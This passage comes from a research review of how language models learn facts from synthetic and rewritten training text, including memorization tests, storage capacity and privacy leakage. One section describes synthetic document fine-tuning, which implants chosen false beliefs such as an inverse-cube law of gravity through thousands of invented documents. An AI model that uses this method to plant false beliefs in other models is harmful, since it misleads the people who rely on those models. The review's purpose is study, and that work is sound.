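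The method also worked on 15 lecture transcripts, a smaller and more technical set of documents totaling 124,000 tokens. Accuracy on exam questions rose from 48.26% to 53.87%, though Yang had few usable paraphrase results for comparison.

Developers have less need to train a model on a synthetic corpus if they can put the right documents in the prompt. When a search system supplied relevant passages, the Llama model without this training scored 60.35% on the questions about the articles and books. The EntiGraph model scored 62.60% with the same help, so training still added a little.

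### A mathematical model of why it helps

A language model learns much more from EntiGraph's text than from the original documents, even though the text is supposed to contain no facts beyond those in the documents. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each entity is a point in a graph. A link from one entity to another means that the documents directly state how the first relates to the second. The language model's knowledge is the set of links that it has memorized.

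At each step, the procedure picks an ordered pair of entities at random and looks for the shortest chain of stated links from the first to the second. If one exists, the synthetic text links the first entity directly to every later entity in the chain. Otherwise, nothing changes. Accuracy is the share of all ordered pairs that have a link.

Suppose a repair manual states that a certain hinge is pure zorvathine and that zorvathine melts in the cold. The three entities (the hinge, zorvathine and the cold) form six ordered pairs. The manual links two of them, hinge to zorvathine and zorvathine to cold, so accuracy starts at 2/6, or 33%. At each step there is a 1 in 6 chance of picking the hinge and the cold, in that order. The synthetic text then states that the hinge melts in the cold, which the manual only implies. No other pair adds anything new, so the expected accuracy after t steps is

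1/3 + 1/6 × [1 − (5/6)^t]

This is about 43% after five steps and 49.6% after twenty, and it never exceeds 50%. The other three links run backward, for example from the cold to the hinge, and no chain leads that way. The real EntiGraph is less restricted, because a text about two entities can mention them in either order.

With longer chains, links fill in at different speeds. Suppose the manual also states that such cold is common in Fairbanks. There are now twelve ordered pairs. The procedure adds the link from the hinge to the cold if it picks either that pair or the hinge and Fairbanks, because the cold lies on the way. The chance is 2 in 12 per step. It adds the link from the hinge to Fairbanks only by picking that exact pair, a 1 in 12 chance. Total accuracy is the sum of several such curves, which Yang and colleagues call a mixture of exponentials:

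accuracy(t) ≈ p + C × [1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − a_k)^t]

Here p is the share of pairs that the documents link directly, and C is the share whose links they only imply. μ(k) is the fraction of implied links whose chance of being added at each step is a_k.

Growth is fast at first, then roughly logarithmic, and stops at a ceiling set by what the documents imply. In a large random graph where each entity has λ outgoing links on average, the ceiling is (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1)). With an average of three links per entity, the ceiling is about 88%.

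The formula fits EntiGraph's measured accuracy closely up to 455 million tokens. This is only modest evidence for the explanation, because a formula with several adjustable parameters can fit many curves that rise and gradually slow down. The results also stop before any plateau, so they don't test the prediction of a ceiling.

The mathematical model assumes that a language model perfectly and permanently learns every relation it trains on, and learns nothing else. Under this assumption, repeating or paraphrasing a known fact adds nothing. Real language models learn far less reliably, so EntiGraph probably also helps by restating the same facts many times in different ways, an effect the mathematical model leaves out.

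Even so, the model captures an advantage that the synthetic text has over paraphrases. Language models are poor at combining two facts from memory, and the synthetic text combines them in advance. A paraphrase of the manual would keep the hinge and the cold in separate sentences, however many times the generator rewrote it.

### How far paraphrases go

Yang and colleagues wrote that an earlier study of paraphrases, *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), had not found consistent improvements. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) cites the same study as evidence that varied rephrasing helps.

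Ovadia and colleagues tested three models with 7 billion weights on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. They fine-tuned each model either on Wikipedia passages about the events or on a version of the data with ten GPT-4 paraphrases of each passage. They also gave the original models, without fine-tuning, relevant passages in the prompt.

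| Model | No training | Original passages | With paraphrases | Untrained, with passages in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Training on paraphrases beat both training on the original passages and no training in all three models, so *Knowledge-Instruct* describes this test more accurately. The inconsistent results came from another part of the study, which used the original text of articles on subjects such as anatomy and astronomy. But the paraphrases closed only a small part of the gap between the untrained model and the same model with passages in its prompt. One could reasonably take this as evidence against paraphrasing as a way to update a model. The paraphrased data also contained much more text, so variety may not account for the whole gain.

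*Knowledge-Instruct* found that accuracy on questions about companies rose with the number of paraphrases of each fact, but began to level off at around three.

*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Kimi Team, also compares rewriting with repetition. The team trained an early checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights on Wikipedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions with short factual answers. Accuracy was 23.76% after ten passes over the original text, 27.39% after ten passes over a single rewrite, and 28.94% after one pass over each of ten rewrites.

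The report fairly presents this as support for rewriting in place of repetition, but about 70% of the improvement came from replacing the original with one rewrite, still repeated ten times. Using ten different rewrites added only 1.55 percentage points, so most of the benefit in this test came from something other than variety. The rewrites may have stated facts more clearly, or the generator may have added knowledge of its own. The prompts asked for different styles and perspectives, so the rewrites were somewhere between paraphrases and reformulations.

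For the final model, the Kimi Team rewrote each corpus at most twice. This would make sense if most of the gain comes from the first rewrite, though it also limits the computation needed to process very large corpora.

### Letting the model choose how to study

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, greatly extended the comparison with paraphrases. In their method, a language model first reads a document and proposes ways to study it. For a historical article, it might suggest a timeline, a comparison with another event, or questions to answer from memory. The model then applies each strategy to the document separately, and the results become training text. In one version, the model is also told what kind of test it will face and generates some possible questions before proposing strategies.

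Lin and colleagues tested this on 3,449 difficult questions from SimpleQA whose answers appear in Wikipedia, and on questions about companies' financial filings. They trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 for 20,000 steps on each type of text, with 10% general text mixed in. Every synthetic method produced about 4 billion words.

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Finding facts in financial filings |
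|---|---|---|
| None | 7.42% | 3.93% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.92% | 18.43% |
| Paraphrases | 25.74% | 43.87% |
| Questions and answers | 47.87% | 44.23% |
| Active Reading, test unknown | 63.33% | 66.18% |
| Active Reading, type of test known | 66.25% | 61.49% |
| None, with the right document in the prompt | 65.85% | 84.71% |

This experiment extended the paraphrases to billions of words, which the EntiGraph comparison did not. Accuracy on the Wikipedia questions leveled off early with paraphrases and rose further before leveling off with questions and answers. With Active Reading, it was still rising at 4 billion words. By then, the model answered about as accurately from training alone as it did when given the article.

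Lin and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing worked less well because the paraphrases left out the answers. They asked a larger model whether 100 of the questions could be answered from the synthetic text each method produced. Most of the answers appeared in the text from every method, and coverage differed little between methods. The synthetic question-answer pairs had the highest coverage, yet models learned less from them than from Active Reading.

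Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity. They measured how many short word sequences the synthetic texts about one document had in common, and found much less overlap with Active Reading than with paraphrases or with questions and answers. This fits the success of Active Reading, but it doesn't explain why questions and answers beat paraphrases by 22 percentage points on the Wikipedia test, since both were highly repetitive by this measure. Practice in answering questions is a more likely reason. It may also contribute to Active Reading's results, because some of its strategies involve questions, though Lee and colleagues' token-matched test suggests that it isn't the only cause.

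As with EntiGraph, a stronger generator was not necessary. The 8-billion-weight model scored 66.25% after training on text from a model its own size, and 62.26% after training on text from a 70-billion-weight model. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model may learn better from text close to its own level.

The method became harder to use with more documents. The articles behind the Wikipedia questions are only about 0.1% of Wikipedia, and accuracy on those questions fell substantially when the researchers added synthetic text about 4 or 16 times as many articles. Accuracy recovered when they raised the learning rate and added much more general text, even though the number of training steps on the original articles stayed the same. Training on other text alongside a set of documents therefore seems to help a model learn them, as it did in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments with invented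 events, but it is still unclear why.

Lin and colleagues then applied Active Reading to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, which produced 1 trillion tokens. They made four passes over this text and an equal amount of general text, for 8 trillion tokens of training. The resulting model, WikiExpert, answered 23.5% of the full SimpleQA correctly, up from 7.3% for its base model. DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 80 times as large, scored 24.9%. On two tests of more common facts, WikiExpert gained only 2.2 and 4.2 percentage points, probably because its base model had already learned many of those facts from the web.

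A 16-point gain on obscure facts is impressive for a small model, but far below the nearly 59-point gain from the small set of articles. Even with a trillion tokens, the model trained much less on each article than in the smaller experiment. The technique is therefore best suited to developers who know which documents matter most. *EVE* (2026), for example, used Active Reading strategies to generate training documents for an Earth observation model.

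### Implanting chosen beliefs

The same approach can teach a model false claims. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains a model on many invented documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Researchers use it to study whether they can control what a model believes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested it on 24 false claims, mostly with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. The claims ranged from plausible news to obvious errors, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

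For each claim, Slocum and colleagues began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim was true. A language model proposed types of documents that might exist there, such as news articles and textbooks, and came up with ideas for individual documents of each type. It then wrote the documents and revised them once. The standard corpus had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and writing it with a small Claude model cost about $80. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because models trained without them tended to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations.

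The researchers tested more than recall. After training a model on documents claiming that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F), they asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told models that their training had included something false, and had another model argue against the claim. Models trained on such documents usually applied and defended the claim, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

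Slocum and colleagues also tested the effect of diversity separately from the number of documents, keeping the total at 40,000 and varying how many different prompts the generator worked from. At the lowest level of diversity, all 40,000 texts were paraphrases of the original description. Diversity made little difference when the researchers asked the model about the claim directly, but it greatly improved performance on tasks where the claim was indirectly relevant.

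This result may explain some of the disagreement between other studies. Paraphrases can be enough for answering direct questions, so a study that tests only those could find no benefit from greater variety. However, a document about bakery safety may state consequences of the higher temperature that the original description leaves out, much as EntiGraph's text states links that its source only implies. Training on those consequences could account for some of the improvement on indirect tasks.

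Models typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, a much smaller set of documents, each repeated more often, worked about as well for the more plausible claims. But for one of the least plausible claims, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 reduced the rate of answers consistent with the claim from 80% to 50%. Two thousand different documents are still a very varied source by the standards of most experiments, so these results don't show that repeating a single text would work.

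Invented documents worked better than the same number of tokens of plain explanatory text that directly stated and supported the false claim.

### Errors introduced by rewriting

If varied documents can make a model believe a false claim, they can also teach it the generator's mistakes. Yang and colleagues first read a few of the books, checked some of the EntiGraph text about them, and found no errors. In Yang's later, more systematic check, people involved in the research compared 150 random sentences from the synthetic corpus with the source documents. They judged 53% of the sentences to be subjective, such as interpretations of a character's motives. The documents supported 94.4% of the remaining 70 or so.

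That is a high rate, but about 6% of factual sentences are still unsupported, and because the sample is so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 11%. If sentences in the corpus average 25 tokens, it contains about 18 million of them, including nearly half a million unsupported statements of fact.

Such errors probably do more harm when they repeat. If a generator invents a different detail each time, most of the other texts about the same subject will contradict or omit it. If it misinterprets a passage, it may make the same mistake in every text about that passage. The result would resemble synthetic document fine-tuning, with many varied texts that repeat the same false claim. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents, but most of their claims contradicted what the model had already learned. A mistake about an obscure document would conflict with less prior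 knowledge, so fewer texts might be enough to teach it.

Yang and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the errors in their corpus did limited damage. They asked models to summarize the articles from memory and used GPT-4 to count false claims. When asked for longer summaries, the model trained on the original documents made many more false claims but included few additional important points. The EntiGraph model included more important points with only a small increase in false claims. In a smaller comparison with equal amounts of text, it also made fewer false claims than a model trained on paraphrases. So paraphrasing does not necessarily lead to fewer false claims than freer rewriting, even though it stays closer to the original.

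The risk is probably greater with difficult material. Yang and colleagues worked mostly with stories and journalism, and they warn that a generator might invent more when writing about a complex research paper. The Kimi Team compared each rewritten passage with its source before training, but still listed factual accuracy across different subjects as an unsolved problem.

Rewriting can also lose information, especially from long documents, which language models tend to shorten. The Kimi Team's system therefore rewrites one segment at a time, with the earlier text as context, and then joins the segments. Checking whether the source supports each synthetic sentence can't reveal what the rewrite left out. Lin and colleagues' test is better suited to finding omissions because it checks whether questions about the original can be answered from the synthetic text.

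## What tests of memorization detect and what they miss

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the model's training text. With a finished model, they usually have to infer what it has learned from its answers. They use some tests to check for memorized passages and others to check for facts. A model may score zero on a test for a memorized passage and still answer every question about what the passage says.

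### How often a fact appears

The simplest method is to count how often a fact, or its subject, appears in the training text. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues estimated how often the subjects of a set of questions appeared in models' training text, and found that models were less likely to answer correctly about the rare ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports the same pattern for OLMo in several languages. At six checkpoints, the probability of a correct answer rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, so going from 10 appearances to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Models with different architectures but the same training data tend to do about equally well on frequent facts and differ mostly on rare ones.

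Frequent facts also appear in more forms, so these results don't show that repetition teaches facts. A fact that occurs 1,000 times could come from one encyclopedia sentence copied onto 1,000 websites, or from 1,000 separately written articles, quizzes and family histories. People both copy existing text about famous subjects and write new text about them, so a correlation with frequency can't separate the effects of the two. The usual counts also include every mention of a subject, whether or not the text states the fact.

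Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, directly studied one kind of variety, the different names that texts use for the same person or thing. To build their test, RedirectQA, they took 14,672 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and collected alternative names from Wikipedia's redirect pages, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. They then asked 13 models the same questions, changing only the name.

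Models often gave a different answer when a question used another name for the same subject. When asked for David Guetta's occupation, Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, correctly answered "DJ", but when asked about Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's, it answered "actor". Sometimes the less official name worked better. The model answered that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly answered that Pepillo II, the same man, played soccer. In a preliminary test with this model, 23.7% of pairs of questions had one right answer and one wrong one. Across all 13 models, small differences in spelling seldom mattered, but other names and abbreviations often did, and initials were especially difficult. Larger models were usually more consistent.

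The 23.7% figure probably overstates how often a model knows a fact but can't recall it under another name. A model that gets a fact about Jack Back wrong may not know that he is David Guetta, which is a separate fact. In a side experiment, Pythia-12B was only modestly good at judging whether two names referred to the same thing. Some of the right answers must also be lucky guesses, since "actor" is a reasonable guess for the occupation of almost any celebrity.

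Nishida and colleagues also split the usual frequency count into mentions of a subject under any name and mentions under the exact name used in the question. For questions that used the Wikipedia title of a subject in Pythia-12B's training data, accuracy correlated at 0.15 with total mentions, holding the exact-name count constant. It correlated at −0.01 with the exact-name count, holding total mentions constant. So text that calls Guetta something else seems to help the model answer questions about "David Guetta". This is some of the best evidence that variety helps models trained on ordinary text, but it is weak. The correlations are small, and subjects with many mentions under many names probably also have many different descriptions.

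### The test for an exact continuation

Most research on memorization in finished models looks for copied passages instead of facts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. The tester takes a sequence from the training data, typically 100 tokens long, and gives the model the first 50. The model generates 50 more, choosing the most probable token each time (greedy decoding). The sequence counts as memorized only if all 50 generated tokens match the original.

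Greedy decoding produces a single output, whereas people who use chatbots usually get outputs that involve some chance. A more informative version of the test therefore calculates the probability that the model would produce the exact continuation:

P(continuation | opening) = Π P(next token | opening, earlier tokens of the continuation)

Cooper and colleagues count a sequence as extractable if this probability is at least 0.001. At that threshold, someone who tried the prompt 1,000 times would expect to get the passage about once. The model must still give the 50 tokens an average probability of about 0.87 each (a geometric mean).

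This test can miss facts that a model has learned from varied restatements. Suppose a model has trained on forty differently worded descriptions of zorvathine and can answer any question about them. A tester prompts it with the first half of one description. Of the next 50 tokens, 40 are facts the model has learned or words that the grammar requires, and for simplicity we assume the model gives each of them a probability of 1. At the other ten, the writer had a choice, such as "melts" or "liquefies", and the model gives the writer's word a probability of 0.3. The probability of the exact continuation is then 0.3¹⁰, or about 1 in 170,000, which is far below the threshold even though the model can answer any question about the passage. The opposite case is the biographies that models memorized but could not answer questions about. This test would detect that memorization, but a question test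 would detect almost none of it.

Positive results also need careful interpretation. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* reports that a model can produce a passage exactly even when a search for matching word sequences finds no copy in its training data. But such cases seem rare in ordinary prose. When Cooper and colleagues tested models on 5,000 Wikipedia sequences written after the models' training cutoff, almost none counted as extractable.

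### Allowing for small differences

Exact matching also misses passages that a model reproduces with a comma out of place. Cooper and colleagues therefore count *near-verbatim* continuations, which differ from the original by at most five edits in 50 tokens. One edit inserts, deletes or replaces a single token. They add up the probabilities of all the continuations v that are close enough to the original continuation s:

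P(near-verbatim) = Σ P(v | opening), for every v within five edits of s

Calculating this sum in full is impossible in practice. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just two tokens out of 50. But if a model has memorized a passage, a few continuations hold nearly all of the probability. Cooper and colleagues find these by extending partial continuations in parallel and keeping the 20 most probable after each token. The search can miss some, so its total is a lower bound on the full sum.

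They tested the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from its training data. The table shows the share of sequences that counted as memorized.

| Method | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

For the same model and text, estimates of how much is memorized differ by a factor of four between the strictest and most lenient methods, so an estimate means little unless the method is reported with it.

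The gap can be much larger for individual passages. In the largest Llama 2 model, a test that allowed edits found 1,606 sequences from *The Great Gatsby* that the exact test had missed. The model could not have produced the exact text of 1,289 of these, because it was choosing from the 40 most probable tokens at each step and the text included a token outside that set. Yet the differences were typically trivial, such as a space after a dash, a spelling variant or a minor change in syntax.

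This measure would probably catch the description of zorvathine in the example above. If the alternatives are all single tokens, the model has about a 15% chance of matching the writer in at least five of the ten places, which leaves at most five edits. But the measure would miss a model that reordered the sentence. Turning "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C" into "Below −10 °C, the metal zorvathine turns liquid" takes eleven word edits, and the original has only eleven words, so the paraphrase is no closer to the original than an unrelated sentence of the same length. Raising the limit would not help, because any limit that admitted the paraphrase would also admit the unrelated sentence.

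### Testing for passages and facts in the same documents

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used their fictional events to measure both verbatim and factual memorization in the same models. They tested verbatim memorization by checking whether a model could produce the last 50 tokens of a document exactly, and factual memorization by asking multiple-choice questions about the events.

Accuracy on the questions rose within the first 500 training steps, during which the models made fewer than five passes over the documents. Even the strongest models could not yet recite all of the endings at that point, so a developer who checked only for exact continuations would have missed much of the early learning. With further training, recitation kept improving while the models got worse at predicting related documents that they had not trained on.

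The two tests would also rank training texts differently. The lists of facts mentioned earlier would rank highest on verbatim memorization and lowest on question accuracy, though models also saw these lists far more often than the other texts.

The question test had problems of its own, including the rise in scores on events left out of training, mentioned earlier. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' exact scores for an 8-billion-weight Llama model, which trained on documents about two thirds of the events, show how large this rise was:

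| Questions about | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.91% | 45.31% |
| Events left out of training | 30.51% | 43.44% |

Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points on events covered in the training documents and by 12.9 on events they did not cover. The half-point difference is well within chance for tests of this size. Almost none of the improvement therefore came from knowledge of particular events.

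Part of the improvement came from a flaw in the questions. The phrase "Western and Eastern" was a wrong option in nearly a third of them, and the untrained model often chose it. Learning to reject it accounts for about a quarter of the model's new correct answers on trained events and 30% of those on the other events. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found no other clear pattern in which questions the model learned to answer.

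### Text planted at random

For their Hubble models, Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each planted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in pretraining. This avoided the main weakness of frequency counts, because texts with many copies were not systematically more famous or better written than texts with few. The planted texts made up only 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus.

The number of copies needed to memorize a text depended on the test. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-weight model, four copies measurably raised the probability of the text, but the model's ability to continue a passage exactly for 100 tokens showed a difference only from 16 copies. Four copies were also enough in a test that separates wording from content. Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, planted one of each pair, and checked which one the model found more probable.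 Because the meaning is the same, a preference for the planted sentence can only come from memory of its words.

*Membership inference* tries to determine from a model's probabilities whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers often score it by how frequently it ranks a text from the training data as more likely to have been included than a text from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For biographies planted in the training data of a 1-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens, the score was 0.51 after one copy, 0.56 after four, 0.70 after 16, 0.93 after 64 and 1.00 after 256. A single copy was almost undetectable, which is consistent with the tiny changes in log-probability that other researchers measured after one exposure.

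Wei and colleagues also planted the same texts, the same number of times, in corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The models trained on the larger corpus memorized the texts less on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data. This works only if the added data contain no more copies of that text. Developers usually enlarge a corpus by adding more web pages, where a leaked address or a popular passage may well appear again, possibly reworded so that a search for duplicates would miss it.

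Whether paraphrases or identical copies seemed to cause more memorization depended on the prompt. When the prompt gave only a name, the 8-billion-weight model did better after training on paraphrases than on identical copies. But when the prompt gave all of a person's other details, the model picked out the missing one 100% of the time after training on identical copies and 89% after training on paraphrases. A tester who used only prompts with all the other details would conclude that paraphrasing protects privacy, while one who used only names could conclude that it makes leaks worse.

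In another comparison, Wei and colleagues planted paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, together with the right answers. The models still scored no better than chance on the original questions, and Wei and colleagues conclude that the models did not generalize from the paraphrases. However, an 8-billion-weight Hubble model trained on the same amount of ordinary text scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model this weak on MMLU may fail to show what it has learned, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

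### How altered copies add up

The tests above treat each passage separately, but a web-scale corpus contains many texts that differ by only a few words. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much such altered copies strengthen a model's memory of the original. They continued pretraining four models, each with about 1 to 3 billion weights, on data that included canaries, which are invented passages planted to test whether they leak. Each canary was 100 tokens long and appeared along with several altered versions. They used membership inference to measure how well the model had memorized the canary.

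Shilov and colleagues express the result as an *exact duplicate equivalent*, ρ. If ten altered copies strengthen memory of the original as much as six exact copies would, ρ is 0.6. Replacing 10 of the 100 tokens gave values of 0.60 to 0.65, depending on the model, and replacing half of them still gave 0.13 to 0.19. Inserting a random token after every 20 tokens reduced ρ only to 0.83 in the one model they tested this on. The models could evidently combine fragments from several imperfect copies, which is why the researchers call this mosaic memory. Mosaic memory may help explain how a model can complete a passage that never appeared verbatim in its training data.

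Near-copies are common. Shilov and colleagues searched a sample of SlimPajama, a large public training corpus, for near-copies of sequences that each occur in it about 1,000 times. They estimate that each sequence has about 4,000 more copies that differ from it by at most 14 edits. Some come from templates, such as the nearly identical Wikipedia articles about small French towns. Counting only exact copies can therefore greatly understate how often a model has trained on a particular wording.

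Paraphrases contributed much less than lightly edited copies, and their contribution followed the wording they had in common with the original:

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Four-token sequences shared with the original | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 7.7 | 0.13 |
| Mistral (7 billion weights) | 15.5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 0.34 |

Even GPT-4o's paraphrases strengthened memory no more than copies with 20 tokens replaced by random ones, which often made the passage nonsensical. Preserving the meaning had only a small effect. With 10 tokens replaced, ρ was 0.65 when the new tokens made sense in context and 0.54 when they were random.

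Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorization depends mostly on wording and little on meaning. This is a fair conclusion about memory for passages, but their method could hardly have detected memory for facts. It scores the probability of the original 100 tokens, so a model that learned every fact in a paraphrase but would express those facts in other words would get little credit. They note that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

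Reordering a passage weakens a model's memory for it but makes the facts in it far easier to extract. When Shilov and colleagues rearranged a canary so that just 10% of its token pairs changed relative order, ρ fell to about 0.53. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, giving each person five sentence orders instead of one raised accuracy on questions from 4% to 70%.

### How much a model can store

Capacity estimates measure how much a model can store in total, usually in *bits per parameter* (weight). A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A birth city picked from 200 possibilities contains log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and all the independent facts about one person in the biography experiments total about 47 bits.

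In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100. By that estimate, the model with 124 million weights in Part 3.1 had room for more than 100 million bits. The facts about the 100,000 people in its training data took up less than 5 million bits, so a lack of space can't explain why it failed to answer questions about them.

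Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, reached a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight by training models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. With real text, a model can predict much of a passage from its general knowledge of language. Morris and colleagues therefore compare it with a reference model that represents what is predictable without memorizing the passage. The memorized information is then roughly

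log₂ [P(text | model) / P(text | reference model)]

If the model assigns a passage 1,000 times the probability that the reference model does, it has memorized about 10 bits of the passage. The two estimates of capacity are compatible, because Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, while Morris and colleagues count everything in a string.

This distinction determines whether paraphrasing changes the result. In the biographies, a program stated each birth city using one of about fifty templates, so the choice of template adds 5.6 bits to the 7.6 bits for the city. A model that memorizes one such sentence has to store about 13 bits, however often the sentence is repeated. If the model memorizes ten different sentences about the same person's birth city word for word, it has to store about 64 bits, but still only 7.6 bits of fact. More wordings would therefore raise a measure of memorized text but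 not a measure of knowledge.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored somewhat more knowledge when each of the 1,000 exposures used new wording than when every exposure used the same text. They suggest that models trained on identical copies waste capacity on memorizing the sentences. These experiments used templates, and nobody has made the same comparison with rewordings of real documents.

### Choosing a test for copying, knowledge or privacy

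Near-verbatim estimates are best suited to testing whether a model will reproduce a protected text. Copyright generally covers the expression of facts and not the facts themselves, so these tests can reasonably exclude explanations of the same facts in different words. Their main gap is that they miss close retellings of a story, which may raise copyright concerns even if they share few words with the original. The tests also assume that the user has the exact opening of the passage, so they don't measure how often a model would reproduce it in response to an ordinary request.

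There is no good substitute for asking questions to test what a model knows, including dangerous knowledge, and the questions need to take several forms. Wei and colleagues planted multiple-choice questions from WinoGrande, a common-sense test, in the training data, then tested the models on the same questions rewritten as sentences with a blank to fill in. Accuracy on the rewritten questions fell as the number of planted copies rose. A researcher who used only this new format would have concluded that training on the answers had reduced the models' knowledge. Using only the planted format, a researcher could have mistaken memorized answers for common sense.

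Privacy requires a test of facts as well, since an address is just as private in a new sentence. The result can depend on how much an attacker already knows. Each of Wei and colleagues' biographies ended with a long identification code. The models could reproduce the code when the prompt contained everything that came before it, but not with any of the tested prompts that contained only the person's name. They gave email addresses with high accuracy whichever prompt was used.

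Even a careful privacy test can miss a leak if it queries the model in only one direction. Wei and colleagues also planted conversations in which users revealed their interests and habits indirectly. When they gave a model a username and asked it to pick the matching description from ten, it did little better than chance. When they gave it the description and asked for the username, the larger model was right up to 34% of the time for conversations that had appeared 64 times. The model had stored the information, but it was much easier to retrieve from the description than from the username.

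## Private and hazardous facts in rewritten training text

A system that rewrites a corpus may also restate facts that nobody wants the model to learn. Suppose a web page about a running club gives a member's full name, Ilse Varga, in its first line and mentions several paragraphs later that "she" has epilepsy. A system that writes ten new texts from every page could produce ten texts about Varga's epilepsy, in several genres and with the details in different orders. Some would probably put her name and diagnosis in the same sentence. In the earlier experiments, models often learned facts best from text like this.

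The argument combines two effects, more exposures and more varied wording. If the developer would otherwise have trained on the page once, ten rewrites mean ten exposures instead of one. If the developer would otherwise have made ten passes over the original page, only the variety changes. There is good evidence that more exposures increase leakage. The evidence that variety also increases leakage of private facts is more limited. It comes mainly from the invented biographies that Wei and colleagues planted, where paraphrases made details easier to extract with some prompts and harder with others. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers plant a private fact once, rewrite the whole corpus and measure how much more the fact leaks.

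### What extra copies do

Bordt and Pawelczyk included canaries in the same pretraining run as their paraphrased facts. They took groups of 4,000 conversations, added a canary of one or more tokens to the end of each conversation, and inserted each conversation 1, 4 or 16 times. They measured privacy risk with membership inference. When the canary was a single very rare token, increasing the number of copies from one to 16 doubled the measured risk. Canaries made of random tokens, or of tokens to which the model assigned low probability, caused significant leakage only at 16 copies.

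A rewriting system might restate a fact roughly that many times, but these copies were identical. The test also shows only whether a conversation was in the training data, not whether someone could extract a secret from it. All the conversations in a rare-token group ended with the same token, so the token appeared thousands of times in training even when each conversation appeared once.

*PANORAMA* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2025) describes a data set that is closer to what a rewriting system would produce. Selvam and Ghosh invented 9,674 people and had a language model write about 40 texts for each: an encyclopedia-style article, followed by social media posts, forum posts, reviews, comments and marketplace listings that reveal some of the person's details. They continued pretraining a model with 7 billion weights on part of this data, and the share of passages it could complete almost correctly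 rose from 8.8% with one copy of each text to 51.2% with 25 copies. But the variety was the same in every condition, so this experiment also measured only the effect of repetition. The same data set could be used for the missing comparison between forty copies of one text about a person and forty different texts that reveal the same details.

### An experiment with medical records

Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, tested rewriting as a way to protect privacy. They generated 5,000 records of fictional patients and added 100 canary records. Each canary record combined another patient's medical history with a new name and a secret, an invented drug such as "Mabsartinib". Twenty canaries appeared once, and four other groups of twenty appeared 4, 16, 32 and 64 times. The researchers fine-tuned two models, a Qwen model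 with 4 billion weights and gpt-oss-20b, on several versions of these records.

In one version, software replaced names, addresses and other identifiers with placeholders. In another, a language model was instructed to paraphrase each record while preserving every medical fact. In a third, which Zhao and colleagues call privacy-aware rewriting, the model was instructed to replace any detail rare enough to help identify the patient with a plausible fictional one, and to leave common information unchanged. The model rewrote each copy of a canary separately, so 64 copies could become 64 different texts.

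They also tried two changes to the training procedure. Differentially private training limits how much any one record can affect the weights and adds random noise to each update. The Goldfish method leaves about a quarter of the tokens out of the training loss.

The researchers measured leakage in two ways. The verbatim test gave a model the original record up to the secret drug, and the semantic test asked which drug, starting with a given letter, the named patient had been prescribed. Both tests scored the *perplexity* of the drug's name. For a name of n tokens, this is

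perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ log P(next token of the name | prompt, earlier tokens of the name)]

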